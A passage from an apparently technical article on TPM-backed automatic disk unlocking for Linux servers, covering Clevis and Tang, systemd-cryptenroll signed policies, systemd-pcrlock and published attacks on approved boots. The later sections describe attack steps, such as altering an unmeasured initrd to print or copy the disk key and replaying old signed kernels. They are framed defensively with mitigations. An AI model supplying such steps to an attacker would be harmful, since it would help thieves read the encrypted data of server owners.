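The tpm2 pin generates a random key, has the TPM encrypt it and stores the result with the encrypted data. By default, it applies no PCR policy. According to the Clevis manual page, an attacker with access to both the encrypted data and the local TPM can decrypt it. With these default settings, a thief who has the whole server could get the key by starting a different operating system.

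The administrator can name PCRs when binding the disk, and the TPM then enforces their exact values through PolicyPCR. As in earlier systems, an update that changes one of those values stops the disk from unlocking automatically. Red Hat advises adding a strong passphrase in case this happens, and refers users to a support article for machines that stop unlocking after an update to shim, the small program that the firmware starts before GRUB.

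### Requiring the TPM and a Tang server

The sss pin uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, the threshold, can rebuild it. With a threshold of two, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. It takes two shares to determine the line, because a line through only one of them could cross the axis anywhere.

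Take a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3, again modulo 23:

f(z) = 7 + 3z

The shares are f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 13. Someone with both can work back along the line to z = 0:

f(0) = 2 × 10 − 13 = 7

Someone with only the first share knows that f(1) = 10, but a secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would fit that just as well, as would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. For a higher threshold, the method uses a polynomial with more coefficients.

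An operator might want a server to unlock only if its TPM's PCRs match the chosen values and at least one of two Tang servers is available. This requires nesting one sss policy inside another. The outer policy has a threshold of two. Clevis seals the first share, 10, in the TPM under those PCR values, and encrypts the second share, 13, under the inner policy. The inner policy has a threshold of one and lists both Tang servers, so either is enough to recover the 13.

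At a normal restart, the TPM returns 10, the client recovers 13 using one Tang server, and Clevis combines them to get 7. In a real policy, the 7 would be a long key that decrypts the disk's passphrase. If the first Tang server is down, the client recovers 13 using the second. If both are down, the client has only the 10, and the disk stays locked.

The nesting is necessary because a single policy requiring any two of the TPM and the two Tang servers would let the Tang servers unlock the drive without the TPM. Anyone who connected the stolen drive to the owner's network could then read it.

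The next table assumes that the TPM's policy covers every measured component that the attacker might change, including the initrd.

| What the attacker does | TPM with PCRs | Tang only | TPM with PCRs, and one of two Tang servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a drive and takes it away | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Puts the drive in another machine on the owner's network | Locked | Unlocks | Locked |
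| Steals the whole server and starts it elsewhere | Unlocks | Locked | Locked |
| Steals the whole server and starts it where it can reach Tang | Unlocks | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Alters the initrd and returns the server | Locked | Unlocks | Locked |

The TPM ties the disk to one machine and its boot software, and Tang ties it to a network. The second Tang server keeps the fleet bootable during an outage, but it slightly weakens secrecy because an attacker who has the first share now needs only one of the two Tang keys. Red Hat prefers giving each Tang server its own keys to copying one set between them, because copying increases the risk of exposure.

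The assumption about the initrd is easy to get wrong. Red Hat's example of a policy that requires both a TPM and a Tang server uses only PCRs 0 and 7. On a server that starts through GRUB and builds its initrd locally, neither register changes when someone replaces the initrd. The TPM would return its share to the altered software, Tang would help that software recover the other share, and the last row of the table would read "Unlocks" in every column. Adding GRUB's PCR 9 to the policy prevents this, but the administrator must then rebind the disk after every kernel or initrd update. It still does not stop an attacker who leaves the measured software unchanged, as a bypass of Clevis showed in 2023.

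## 2021 and 2022: systemd-cryptenroll and signed PCR policies

With Clevis, an administrator who wants the TPM to check the kernel and initrd has to rebind the disk after updating either one. In March 2021, version 248 of systemd, which already unlocked disks at start-up on most Linux distributions, added systemd-cryptenroll to bind LUKS2 disks to a TPM. In October 2022, version 252 let the tool bind a disk to a signing key instead of particular PCR values, so a server could accept kernels built after the administrator sealed its disk key.

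### Adding a TPM to a LUKS2 disk

The administrator first opens the disk with a credential it already accepts, such as a passphrase, because a new key slot needs a copy of the volume key. systemd-cryptenroll then does four things:

1. It generates a random secret.
2. It seals the secret to the TPM under a policy.
3. It adds a key slot that the secret opens.
4. It writes a token to the LUKS2 header.

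The token holds the sealed object, the number of its key slot and the list of PCRs. Since version 255, the tool can also seal a secret using only the public half of a TPM's storage root key, so an operator can prepare a disk for a server in another building.

At start-up, the initrd runs systemd-cryptsetup, which reads the token, loads the sealed object into the TPM and runs the policy commands. If the TPM returns the secret, systemd-cryptsetup opens the key slot and passes the volume key to the kernel. If it doesn't, someone has to type a passphrase or recovery key.

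systemd-cryptenroll can generate the recovery key. It is a long random string made of characters that are easy to type, and an administrator can also scan it from the screen as a QR code. Because it does not involve the TPM, it still works if the motherboard fails.

The tool can also require a PIN, which is off by default and may contain any characters. Wrong entries count towards a TPM-wide lockout, so a few bad guesses at a disk's PIN could block other uses of the TPM for a long time.

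### The default binding

According to the first manual text, systemd bound new keys to PCR 7 by default (systemd, 2020). The laptop owner on ArchWiki whose disk stopped unlocking after a firmware update blamed a change to PCR 7.

systemd's *CHANGES WITH 258* (2025) dropped that default because Secure Boot policies now change at least as often as firmware code. According to systemd's manual page for version 261, a release candidate from May 2026, the tool now binds to no PCRs by default. Like the default for Clevis's tpm2 pin, this protects a stolen drive but not a stolen server.

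However, if systemd-cryptenroll finds a public key for signed policies in one of its standard directories, it binds the disk to signed values of PCR 11. It also automatically uses a policy file from systemd-pcrlock, a later tool, if one exists. A server booted from a suitable unified kernel image already has the public key in place. The same command can therefore produce a strict policy on one server and an empty one on another, so an administrator should check the token to see which policy was applied.

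### Sealing to a signing key

Exact PCR values and PolicyOR both require the administrator to know the acceptable values when sealing the key. Lennart Poettering, who co-created systemd, argued in the mailing-list thread *systemd-cryptenroll with TPM2* for signed PCR policies rather than changing the disk whenever PCRs change.

These use the TPM command PolicyAuthorize. Suppose a server has started and PCR 11 holds the value *v*. The unlocking software runs PolicyPCR as before, which gives the session the digest

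p = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || {11} || H(*v*))

The software also has a signature that someone made in advance. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 3* (2016) defines what the signature covers:

aHash = H(approvedPolicy || policyRef)

Here *approvedPolicy* is the policy digest the signer has approved, and *policyRef* is an optional label. The TPM checks the signature and returns a ticket, an HMAC made with a secret that only the TPM holds. The TPM can later use the ticket to confirm that it has already verified this signature.

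The software then runs PolicyAuthorize, and the TPM makes two checks. The approved digest must equal the session's current digest, and the ticket must match the approved digest, the label and the signing key. If both checks pass, the TPM resets the session digest to zero and computes a new one:

d₁ = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyAuthorize || name of the signing key)

d = H(d₁ || policyRef)

A key's name is a hash of its public part. The PCR values no longer appear anywhere in the result, so every approved kernel leads to the same *d*:

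| | Kernel A | Kernel B, released later |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 11 in the initrd | v_A | v_B |
| Session digest after PolicyPCR | p_A | p_B |
| Signature needed | One over H(p_A \|\| policyRef) | One over H(p_B \|\| policyRef) |
| Session digest after PolicyAuthorize | d | d |

The sealed object's policy digest is *d*. An administrator can calculate *d* from the public key alone, in a trial session that skips both checks, so the enrolment doesn't depend on which kernel is running. If a signature is available, systemd-cryptenroll tests that it matches the current PCR values before writing the new slot. Without a signature to test, the administrator could enrol a public key for which nobody ever produces a usable signature.

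Suppose an attacker has replaced the initrd, so that PCR 11 holds v_X. The signature for kernel A is public, so the attacker can present it and the TPM will confirm that it is genuine. But PolicyAuthorize will fail because the session digest is p_X, not p_A. The attacker could instead sign p_X with their own key. PolicyAuthorize would then succeed, but the final digest would depend on the name of the attacker's key, so the TPM would refuse to unseal the object.

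### One kernel update, from build to boot

An operator might build unified kernel images for 2,000 servers and enroll one public key on all their disks. When a new kernel comes out, the operator's build server collects the kernel, an initrd, a command line and a short description of the operating system.

A tool named systemd-measure then predicts PCR 11. It starts from a register of zeros and repeats the extends that the stub, the small program at the front of the image, will perform at boot. For each section of the file, these cover the section's name and then its contents. If the result is *x*, the value at the moment of unlocking will be

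v_B = H( x || H("enter-initrd") )

because the initrd extends that string before it opens the disk.

The build server computes the policy digest p_B from v_B and signs it. It needs a separate signature for each combination of boot stage and hash algorithm that a server's TPM might use for its PCRs. According to the systemd-measure manual, the defaults are four algorithms and four stages, which makes 16 signatures. The signing command also needs a TPM on the build server, according to the manual, even though the signatures are not tied to that TPM.

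Most builders run systemd-measure through ukify, which assembles the image. ukify puts the signatures in a section named .pcrsig and the public key in one named .pcrpkey. The stub measures every section except .pcrsig, because the signatures depend on the value that the measurements produce. Finally, the build server signs the whole file for Secure Boot, usually with a different key.

Each server receives one new file and copies it to its boot partition. The LUKS2 header and the sealed object do not change. After the restart, the stub measures the sections into PCR 11 and puts the signatures and public key where the initrd can read them. The initrd extends PCR 11 with "enter-initrd", and systemd-cryptsetup runs PolicyPCR and PolicyAuthorize. The session digest is now *d*, so the TPM returns the secret and the disk unlocks.

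The same signatures work on all 2,000 servers because PCR 11 depends only on the file, so one signing job saves staff from typing a recovery key on each server. A faulty signing job could also leave all 2,000 at a recovery prompt, so restarting a few first is sensible. The previous image remains available as a fallback, and its signature remains valid. Unfortunately, this also lets an attacker start an old image with a known flaw, a problem systemd's developers dealt with only later.

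None of this works on a server that starts through GRUB with a separate kernel and initrd. By default, systemd makes its start-up measurements only if the machine booted through the stub, so PCR 11 stays at zero there. Sealing a key to that value would give almost no protection, since any other operating system that doesn't change PCR 11 would match it.

### Signing for separate boot phases

systemd extends PCR 11 with six strings over a server's normal life, from "enter-initrd" to "final" at the end of shutdown, and each extend ends one phase and begins another. A signature for one phase is useless in the next because the register has a different value.

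In 2023, Felix Rubio, a systemd user, sealed a disk to the exact value of PCR 11 on a running machine. By then the register no longer held the value it has in the initrd, so the TPM would not release the key at the next boot. Poettering (2023), in *Enrolling PCR11 does not work as expected*, replied that the developers had not designed PCR 11 for sealing to exact values. They expected administrators to enrol one public key and supply a signature for each boot phase in which they needed the secret.

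A disk key should be available only in the initrd. But systemd-measure signs four boot phases by default, including normal operation, so an intruder with administrator rights can still unseal a disk key sealed to the default public key long after the disk is open.

The manual's solution is a second signing key, which signs the same image for the initrd phase only:

| Phase | Strings in PCR 11 so far | General key | Initrd-only key |
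|---|---|---|---|
| Initrd | enter-initrd | Signed | Signed |
| Early boot from the root disk | and leave-initrd | Signed | Not signed |
| Services starting | and sysinit | Signed | Not signed |
| Normal operation | and ready | Signed | Not signed |
| Shutdown | and shutdown | Not signed | Not signed |

The general key is for secrets that services need while the server is running, such as a database password. In the manual's example, the image carries only this key in .pcrpkey, and systemd-cryptenroll uses it unless the administrator names the other key. An administrator who follows the example but forgets to name the other key will create the stricter signatures without using them.

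### What PCR 11 depends on

PCR 11 is zero when the firmware hands over control, whatever program the firmware starts. If that program is hostile, it can extend PCR 11 with the measurements of an approved image, add "enter-initrd" and present the public signature, all without running the image. A signed PCR 11 policy therefore needs another mechanism, normally Secure Boot, to control which program runs first.

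The kernel command line is another gap. If Secure Boot is off, the stub accepts a command line from the boot loader and records it in PCR 12. Someone at the console could then change how an approved initrd behaves, perhaps to get a shell, without changing PCR 11. If Secure Boot is on, the stub ignores the boot loader's command line and uses the one in the image.

Adding PCR 7 to the policy covers both cases as long as the attacker has to turn Secure Boot off. systemd can put an exact-value condition after the signed one, which gives the sealed object the digest

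H( d || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || {7} || H(PCR 7) )

This ties the disk to a Secure Boot configuration while leaving the kernel free to change. It does not protect against an attacker who finds a suitable program that the firmware accepts. *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, Poettering's 2022 essay setting out the design, concedes that the industry's usual Secure Boot keys are too broad to do more than exclude known bad code. It recommends installing the vendor's own keys where possible, to make it harder to pass off a rogue program as an approved image.

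A server operator who controls the firmware settings can follow that advice, but an exact PCR 7 value brings back the problem of updates. The release notes for systemd version 258 recommend letting systemd-pcrlock manage PCR 7 alongside a signed policy for PCR 11.

### Poettering's case for vendor-signed images

In 2022, Poettering criticized Linux distributions for fragile updates as well as unsigned initrds. Each new kernel required generating an initrd and boot scripts locally and copying several files to the boot partition. Vendors could not predict the measurements of files generated on each customer's machine.

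Poettering proposes building the initrd on the vendor's servers and shipping it inside a unified kernel image, so that an update replaces one file. He also assigns registers according to who controls their contents. PCR 11 belongs to the operating system vendor, PCR 12 to the administrator and PCR 15 to the individual machine. If the vendor's code and the administrator's settings shared a register, neither the vendor nor the administrator could predict its value without knowing the other's part.

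The argument also applies to any application that uses the TPM to protect its own secret. If the secret were sealed to exact PCR values, the application would have to reseal it before every update, which Poettering considered unrealistic on a general-purpose system. An application that seals to the vendor's public key doesn't have to be notified of updates.

The design assumes that all the software involved will regularly have vulnerabilities, so it needs a way to withdraw old images. The essay described one, but systemd did not yet have it. The design also assumes that the vendor can keep its signing keys safe, for example in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that makes signatures without revealing the private key.

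### Complexity and fragility

One early complaint was that the proposal depended on UEFI, the standard firmware interface that unified kernel images rely on. Peter summed up the proposal as "Good bye grub, hello UEFI lock-in" on the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source alternative to manufacturers' firmware. The dependence matters to people who run other firmware, but most servers already start through UEFI.

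Complexity is a more serious problem. Six months after Poettering's explanation, Rubio (2024) posted a new update routine in *unlocking LUKS volume using PCRs and UKI* that still resealed the disk to an exact PCR 11 value for each kernel. The routine also gave ukify a signing key, but Rubio could not tell from three sets of documentation what the key would do. Two years later, errorteapot (2026) told Fedora's security team in *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM* that there was still little guidance on choosing PCRs. errorteapot also complained that systemd-cryptenroll does not warn users who select a register that holds no measurements by default.

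These are only two users, but their confusion is understandable. A correct setup involves two kinds of signature, at least two PCRs and possibly a second key for the initrd, and a mistake in any of them can leave the disk poorly protected even though it unlocks normally. A distribution or a large operator can get this right once and test it, but someone maintaining a single machine has to do the same work for much less benefit.

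openSUSE's experience also suggests that signed policies can be fragile. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026) announced that the distribution was removing pcr-oracle, its tool for making them. One reason was the reuse of old signed policies. The other was maintenance. Any change in the order or structure of the event log required a change to pcr-oracle's source code, and the developers, who also had to support two boot loaders, described the tool as effectively broken.

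That experience is evidence against signing predictions of the whole boot, which is why the event log matters. It is weaker evidence against Poettering's design, where the signer predicts the value of one register that starts at zero and depends on one file. This narrower prediction is more reliable because it leaves the firmware and boot loader to other parts of the policy.

### Who holds the signing key

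The policy-signing key does not decrypt anything, so a thief who has it and a stolen drive still needs the server's TPM. A thief who has the key and the whole server can build an image whose initrd saves the disk key, sign the PCR 11 value that the image will produce, and boot it. If the policy covers only PCR 11, the TPM releases the secret. The same method works on a server that the attacker alters and returns to its owner, who would see a normal boot.

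If the policy also includes PCR 7, the attacker needs the firmware to accept the image as well. An attacker who steals only the Secure Boot key can do as much damage by signing a program that fakes the PCR 11 measurements. Poettering's essay recommends using each policy key for exactly one operating system but allows the Secure Boot key to be used more broadly. That broader use is risky for disk encryption, because restricting the policy key can't make up for sharing the Secure Boot key with many other products.

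A distribution can keep the signing key in an HSM and sign for its customers. Each customer then depends on the distribution's build system, and every image signed under that key can unlock the customer's disks. If the key were stolen, all the machines enrolled under it would be affected, although the attacker would still need physical access to each one or control of what it boots. Customers also can't add a driver to the measured initrd without invalidating the distribution's signature.

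An operator who runs checkpoint servers is probably better off holding the signing key, because nobody outside the organisation can then approve a boot image. systemd-measure has supported signing with hardware tokens since version 256. Since version 258 it can also print the policy digest, so staff can sign it on a separate machine with a key the build server can't access. A token stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the build server may still be able to submit a malicious image for signature. The operator therefore has to check what goes into each image as well as protect the key.

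Rubio's routine kept the policy-signing key and the Secure Boot key in the administrator's home directory on the machine they protected. If that directory is on the encrypted disk, a thief can't read the keys while the server is off. An intruder with administrator rights can copy both keys, or use them there to approve an altered initrd. Such an intruder can already read the unlocked disk, but the keys also let them keep access after a restart and unlock the server if they later get hold of the machine. Using separate keys for each machine at least limits the damage to one server.

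If a signing key is stolen, the operator has to sign the next image with a new key, enrol that key on every disk and erase the old slots, because the old public key is part of each sealed object's policy. As with Tang, an old copy of a disk's header can still help an attacker recover the volume key, but here the attacker also needs access to that server's TPM.

Clearing the TPM stops it from unlocking the disk. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, the clear command replaces the seed from which the TPM derives its storage root key, so the TPM can no longer load anything sealed before the clear. The operator then needs the recovery key to open the disk and enrol the TPM again.

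### Why firmware PCRs are different

A vendor can sign expected values for PCR 11 because it produces everything measured into that register. The contents of PCRs 0 to 7 come from several manufacturers and from the individual machine, so no single vendor can sign for them in the same way. PCR 1 typically includes serial numbers, and PCR 5 covers the disk's partition table, so they can differ even between servers of the same model.

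Different combinations of firmware versions also increase the number of signatures needed. A fleet with three versions of motherboard firmware, four of network-card firmware and two of accelerator firmware could have 24 different pairs of values in PCRs 0 and 2. Covering PCRs 0, 2 and 11 for five supported kernels would therefore require 120 signatures for each hash algorithm and boot phase. A distribution would need signatures for every server model its customers might own, including hardware it had never seen.

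Manufacturers could publish signed values for their own components, but Poettering's essay notes that the firmware and TPM specifications generally don't provide for this. An operator with identical servers could record and sign the values, then repeat this after each firmware update.

Each server can predict its own firmware values much more easily because it has the event log from its last boot. But if it signs those predictions itself, it has to hold the signing key. systemd's developers took another approach with systemd-pcrlock, which keeps the approved policy in the TPM instead of relying on a signature. The policy covers the individual machine's firmware, extension cards and configuration. Slides from the 2024 open-source software conference FOSDEM described systemd-pcrlock as a very new tool for managing policies locally.

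## 2023 to 2026: policies kept inside the TPM with systemd-pcrlock

A signature on a PCR policy has no expiry date. Once an operator or distribution has signed a kernel's PCR 11 value, every enrolled TPM keeps accepting that signature, even after someone finds a serious flaw in the kernel.

openSUSE describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker copies the kernel, the initrd and the signed policy from the boot partition, which is unencrypted because the firmware has to read it. They wait until someone publishes a vulnerability in those versions, then copy the old files back. At the next start the PCRs match the old policy, the signature is valid and the disk unlocks, with the attacker ready to exploit the flaw. Secure Boot doesn't prevent this unless the firmware's list of forbidden programs covers the old kernel.

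An operator can retire old signatures by creating a new signing key and enrolling it on every disk, but doing so after each flaw would bring back most of the work that signed policies save. Still, in a November 2024 reply to Poettering, the security researcher Jann Horn listed protection against booting a badly outdated system among the requirements for unattended unlocking.

systemd-pcrlock, which arrived in version 255 of systemd in December 2023, keeps the approved policy in the TPM's own non-volatile storage. Replacing the stored policy withdraws the old one.

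### From the event log to a prediction

systemd-pcrlock first reads the event logs of the current boot, one from the firmware and one from systemd. According to systemd's manual page, the tool checks the combined log against the PCRs and then tries to match every record to a known boot component.

Each component has a small file that lists, in order, the measurements the component should produce. The file names start with a three-digit number that gives the component's place in the boot, such as 250 for early firmware code and 750 for the "enter-initrd" marker. A component can also have several permitted variants. The example in systemd's description of these files has two versions of the Fedora kernel in one directory.

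Administrators can generate most of these files with the tool. Given a unified kernel image, it calculates what the image will add to PCRs 4 and 11, even if the server has never started it. It can also calculate the next value of PCR 7 from the current Secure Boot settings. For firmware code, it normally has no data to calculate from, so it copies the records from the current log unless the manufacturer has supplied component files.

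systemd-pcrlock then works out the PCR values that every combination of variants would produce, and turns them into a policy made of PolicyPCR and PolicyOR commands.

### Keeping the policy in an NV index

The tool writes the digest of this policy to an NV index. The disk's sealed secret refers to the index through the command PolicyAuthorizeNV, which compares the session's current digest with the one in the index. If they are equal, the TPM resets the session digest to zero and computes

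d = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyAuthorizeNV || name of the NV index)

The index's name is a hash of its number, attributes and access rules. It doesn't depend on the policy stored in the index, so *d* stays the same when the policy changes, and the disk key doesn't need to be resealed. PolicyAuthorize also allows new policies without resealing, but it accepts every policy that the key's owner has ever signed, while PolicyAuthorizeNV accepts only the policy currently in the index.

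The initrd still needs the list of permitted values to run the right commands. systemd-pcrlock keeps this list under /var, which is usually on the encrypted disk, so at first the initrd could not read it in time to unlock that disk. In January 2024, a user on ArchWiki concluded that the tool had no effect on their root disk. Since version 256, systemd-pcrlock also puts a copy of the list on the boot partition, and the stub passes it to the initrd. An attacker who edits that copy gains nothing, because the changed list produces a digest that doesn't match the index.

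### Two boot loaders and three kernels

Suppose a server may start either of two boot loaders, A and B, and any of three unified kernel images, 1, 2 and 3. The firmware measures both the loader and the image into PCR 4, so PCR 4 has six permitted values:

| | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Loader B | B1 | B2 | B3 |

PCR 11 depends only on the image. When the initrd unlocks the disk, PCR 11 has three permitted values, K1, K2 and K3, and PCRs 0, 2 and 7 have one each.

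The policy starts with a single PolicyPCR over PCRs 0, 2 and 7, which gives the session a digest *p*. PCR 4 then needs six branches, one for each value. The branch for loader B and kernel 2 is

b_B2 = H(p || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || {4} || H(B2))

and PolicyOR joins the six into one digest:

q = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyOR || b_A1 || b_A2 || b_A3 || b_B1 || b_B2 || b_B3)

PolicyOR starts again from zero, but this doesn't drop the condition on PCRs 0, 2 and 7, because *p* is an input to every branch. PCR 11 gets three branches in the same way, this time starting from *q*:

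c_2 = H(q || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || {11} || H(K2))

r = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyOR || c_1 || c_2 || c_3)

The NV index holds *r*. When the server starts loader B and kernel 2, the session digest goes from 0 through *p*, b_B2, *q* and c_2 to *r*. The session digest now matches the index, so PolicyAuthorizeNV replaces the session digest with *d*, and the TPM releases the secret.

If someone then publishes a flaw in kernel 1, the administrator deletes that kernel's component file and runs the tool again. This leaves four branches for PCR 4 and two for PCR 11, so the calculation produces a different digest, *r′*, which the tool writes to the index. The LUKS2 header and the sealed object don't change.

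An attacker who saved kernel 1 can put it back, along with the old list of permitted values. The session will still reach *r*, but the index now holds *r′*, so PolicyAuthorizeNV fails. With the new list, the first PolicyOR fails because the list no longer contains b_B1. To unseal the key with kernel 1, the attacker would have to write *r* back to the index or restore an old copy of the TPM's storage. Researchers have managed to restore old storage on some firmware TPMs.

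The administrator should restart the server on kernel 2 or 3 before removing kernel 1's file. If the server is still running kernel 1 when the file is removed, the event log contains measurements that match no component. systemd-pcrlock then leaves PCRs 4 and 11 out of the new policy, and the server will unlock for any kernel that passes the remaining checks.

In a fleet of 2,000 servers, each server has its own index to update. The servers can do this themselves, but one that is switched off or fails to run the tool keeps accepting kernel 1.

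Once a server is stolen, the policy in its TPM index never changes again, so the thief can keep the server until someone finds a flaw in a kernel that was current on the day of the theft. systemd-pcrlock protects a stolen server only against kernels that the owner withdrew before the theft. It helps more when someone alters a server and returns it, because the owner keeps updating the policy.

### When the prediction is incomplete

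A wrong prediction would lock the disk at the next restart, so systemd-pcrlock omits a PCR from the policy if the log doesn't reproduce the register's value, if the log contains a record the tool can't identify, or if the tool has a file for a component that never appeared in the log. These omissions keep the server bootable but can weaken the policy without the administrator noticing.

In the 2025 mailing-list thread *systemd-pcrlock silently ignores user requested PCRs downgrading security*, Poettering advised people who want explicit control to use systemd's simpler PCR options instead of pcrlock. Andrei Borzenkov replied that he needed pcrlock to allow several kernels. Sixteen months later, systemd 262 added a strict option, off by default, that makes the command fail if it can't include every requested PCR. The option is worth enabling on a server that holds anything valuable.

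The default selection also leaves out PCR 9. If a server doesn't use a unified kernel image, the administrator has to add PCR 9, or an altered initrd could pass the policy check.

Firmware updates need preparation, because the server can't predict the measurements of firmware it has never run. The manual's procedure is to remove the firmware component files, rebuild the policy, install the update and restart. A systemd service, if enabled, then records the new firmware's measurements and adds them to the policy. Until then, the policy doesn't check PCRs 0 and 2, and the service will approve whatever firmware it finds, including firmware an attacker altered during that window.

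PCRs 1 and 3, which hold firmware settings, are harder still. Some machines measure processor voltages or temperatures into them, so the values change between boots. The manual recommends locking them only in virtual machines or on hardware the administrator knows well.

### The recovery PIN

A PIN protects the NV index, because anyone who could write to the index could approve their own kernel. By default, systemd-pcrlock generates the PIN, never displays it and stores it encrypted in the policy file. The TPM decrypts the PIN only if the machine satisfies the policy already in the index, so an approved system can update its own policy without anyone entering the PIN.

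If the policy falls out of date, perhaps because someone updated the firmware without preparing, the machine can't recover the PIN by itself. An administrator who chose the PIN, or had the tool display it, can type it in and write a new policy. Without the PIN, an administrator has to unlock the disk with its recovery key, create a new policy and enrol the disk again.

Automatic policy updates also help an intruder who has administrator rights on a running server. The default policy covers the whole period from the initrd to normal operation, so the intruder can get the PIN, add a component file for an altered initrd and approve that initrd. Storage will then unlock as usual at the next boot. If the policy is instead signed with a key kept on another machine, the intruder can't approve anything new. Limiting the policy to the initrd phase would keep the PIN from the intruder, but the running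 system could no longer update its policy unattended.

### Requiring a vendor's approval as well

Requiring both a local policy and a vendor's signature would be better than requiring either alone, because the local policy can revoke old kernels and the signature can stop a compromised server from approving its own kernels. Combining them in a TPM is awkward because PolicyAuthorize and PolicyAuthorizeNV each reset the session digest, so the final digest has no record of whichever ran first.

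Borzenkov (2024), in *PCR signing / enrolling on UKI and validation by systemd-cryptenroll*, suggested getting around this by making the vendor's signature one of the conditions in the policy that the NV index holds. Poettering agreed that this would work technically, but objected that the disk key would then depend on the local policy alone, and whoever controlled that policy could drop the vendor's condition. Poettering wanted the sealed object itself to require both the vendor's signature and the local policy. The vendor's signed policy also couldn't refer to the index, because each machine allocates its own and the vendor can't know its name in advance.

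Poettering is right about this, and it matters because the intruder who rewrites the index could also remove the vendor's condition while adding the altered initrd.

Systemd 257 let a disk require both a signed policy and a local one (*Systemd 257 released*, 2024). It combines them outside the TPM's policy language. The TPM seals two separate secrets, one under each policy, and systemd joins them to open the disk. Poettering (2025), in *systemd & TPM in 2025*, called this method "key sharding". An intruder who rewrites the local policy gets only one secret, as does an attacker who restores an old signed kernel.

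Two sealed objects are slightly weaker than one object with both conditions, because the two checks don't have to happen in the same boot. An attacker could collect one secret from a boot that satisfies the vendor's policy and the other from a boot that satisfies the local policy. This is still considerably harder than defeating either policy alone.

### openSUSE drops pcr-oracle

On 11 March 2026, openSUSE announced that the next version of sdbootutil, its tool for managing boot files and disk enrolment, would no longer include pcr-oracle. The tool already used systemd-pcrlock by default, and used pcr-oracle's signed policies only on TPMs that lacked PolicyAuthorizeNV.

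The reasons for moving from pcr-oracle to systemd-pcrlock were that old signed policies could be reused and that pcr-oracle's source code needed upkeep. When the event log changes, systemd-pcrlock needs only new component files, not changes to its source code.

openSUSE had less to lose from the move than some operators would. Its signed policies were flexible partly because the private key could stay on the server's own encrypted disk, where the server could sign a policy for each new kernel or snapshot. An intruder with administrator rights could have used that key too. An operator who signs on a separate machine has a stronger reason to keep signed policies, and to combine them with a local policy instead of replacing them.

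Migration means removing the old TPM enrolment and creating a new one. It requires a TPM that implements revision 1.38 of the specification, which dates from 2016. For older TPMs, openSUSE offers a password. A password is fine for a laptop, but a server with an older TPM would lose unattended unlocking unless its owner set up another method, such as Tang.

### The systemd releases of 2026

systemd 261, released in June 2026, changed some of the values that policies have to predict. According to the release notes, a new service extends a separator into PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 early in boot. This protects the firmware's measurements on machines whose firmware fails to add its own separator. The boot loader and stub also began measuring some hardware identification data into PCR 1, because some firmware omits it. The separator may affect existing TPM policies, according to the same notes,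 so this update also needs a trial on a few servers.

Version 262 followed on 22 September. It added the strict option and removed PCR 12 from systemd-pcrlock's default selection, where an earlier manual page had listed it. Servers that run without Secure Boot should add the register back so that the policy still covers a command line supplied by the boot loader. Linuxiac's *Systemd 262 Released With Static PID 1 Builds* (2026) reports an optional first-boot wizard that adds other ways to unlock a disk that relies on unattended TPM unlocking.

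The tool's future has become less certain. The earlier manual page called it experimental but likely to become a regular part of systemd. The page for version 262.1 says it will be stabilised in a future release, but also that it "may also possibly be removed". Every disk that depended on it would then need a new enrolment, so an operator who adopts it should keep a working recovery key for each server and a tested way to re-enrol the fleet.

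## 2023 to 2026: software attacks that start from an approved boot

systemd-pcrlock can limit a disk key to an exact list of boot software and withdraw old versions from it, but the TPM still tests only what the PCRs hold when it unseals the key. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers found several ways to get the key, or the data it protects, from machines whose PCRs held approved values. None of these attacks break the encryption or extract secrets from the TPM itself. They do require physical access to the machine or the ability to write to its disk, so they matter most when someone steals a whole server or alters one and returns it.

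### An initrd outside the policy

The simplest failure is a policy that omits the initrd. Security Innovation, a company that tests software security, demonstrated this on Ubuntu 22.04 with Clevis bound to PCRs 0, 2, 4, 7 and 8. That selection leaves out PCR 9, where GRUB records the initrd. Several online guides recommended a similar selection.

The tester moved the drive to a second computer and opened the unencrypted boot partition. Its initrd contains the script that gets the disk key from the TPM. The tester changed the script to also display the key, repacked the initrd and returned the drive to the first computer. At the next start, all five registers held their usual values, so the TPM released the key and the script printed it on the screen.

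Adding PCR 9 to the policy fixes this, though other boot loaders may use different registers. An administrator can test a GRUB server by making a harmless change to its initrd and restarting it. If the disk still unlocks automatically, the policy does not cover the initrd.

Manufacturers have made the same mistake. In early 2026, Darren McDonald of the security company AmberWolf examined several thin clients, small desktop computers that display sessions running on a remote server. CyberInsider's *Unpatched HP ThinPro flaw allows bypass of disk encryption protections* (2026) reports that HP's ThinPro system sealed its disk key to PCRs 0, 2 and 4 only, which left out the kernel and the initrd. McDonald confirmed the attack on two second-hand models, one running ThinPro 8.1.0 and the other ThinPro 9.0.0.

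McDonald's altered initrd copied the key to the unencrypted boot partition and then unlocked the disk, so the machine started normally. Anyone who later removed the drive could read the 32-byte key and decrypt everything, including stored credentials and password hashes. An attacker could do this to a server and return it without the owner noticing.

McDonald reported the flaw to HP on 22 February 2026 and published it on 8 August, when HP had still not released a fix. McDonald advised owners to turn on Secure Boot and set a firmware password in the meantime. Both measures make tampering harder, but the TPM still doesn't check the initrd.

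A forum post, *Why PureBoot is superior security* (2026), argues that PureBoot, a boot system based on coreboot, would have caught the change. PureBoot checks the boot partition against signatures made with the owner's security dongle and warns the user if a file has changed. A warning works for a laptop, but a server that restarts unattended has nobody to read it, so the server would have to keep the disk locked instead.

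McDonald also found two flaws in IGEL OS, another thin-client system, that an attacker could exploit without altering any program. In the first, the signed boot loader read settings from an unsigned, unencrypted area of the disk. VulnCheck's *IGEL OS 12 11 boot registry parameter injection via unsigned configuration area* explains that an attacker could use this area to add kernel command-line options without causing a PCR mismatch.

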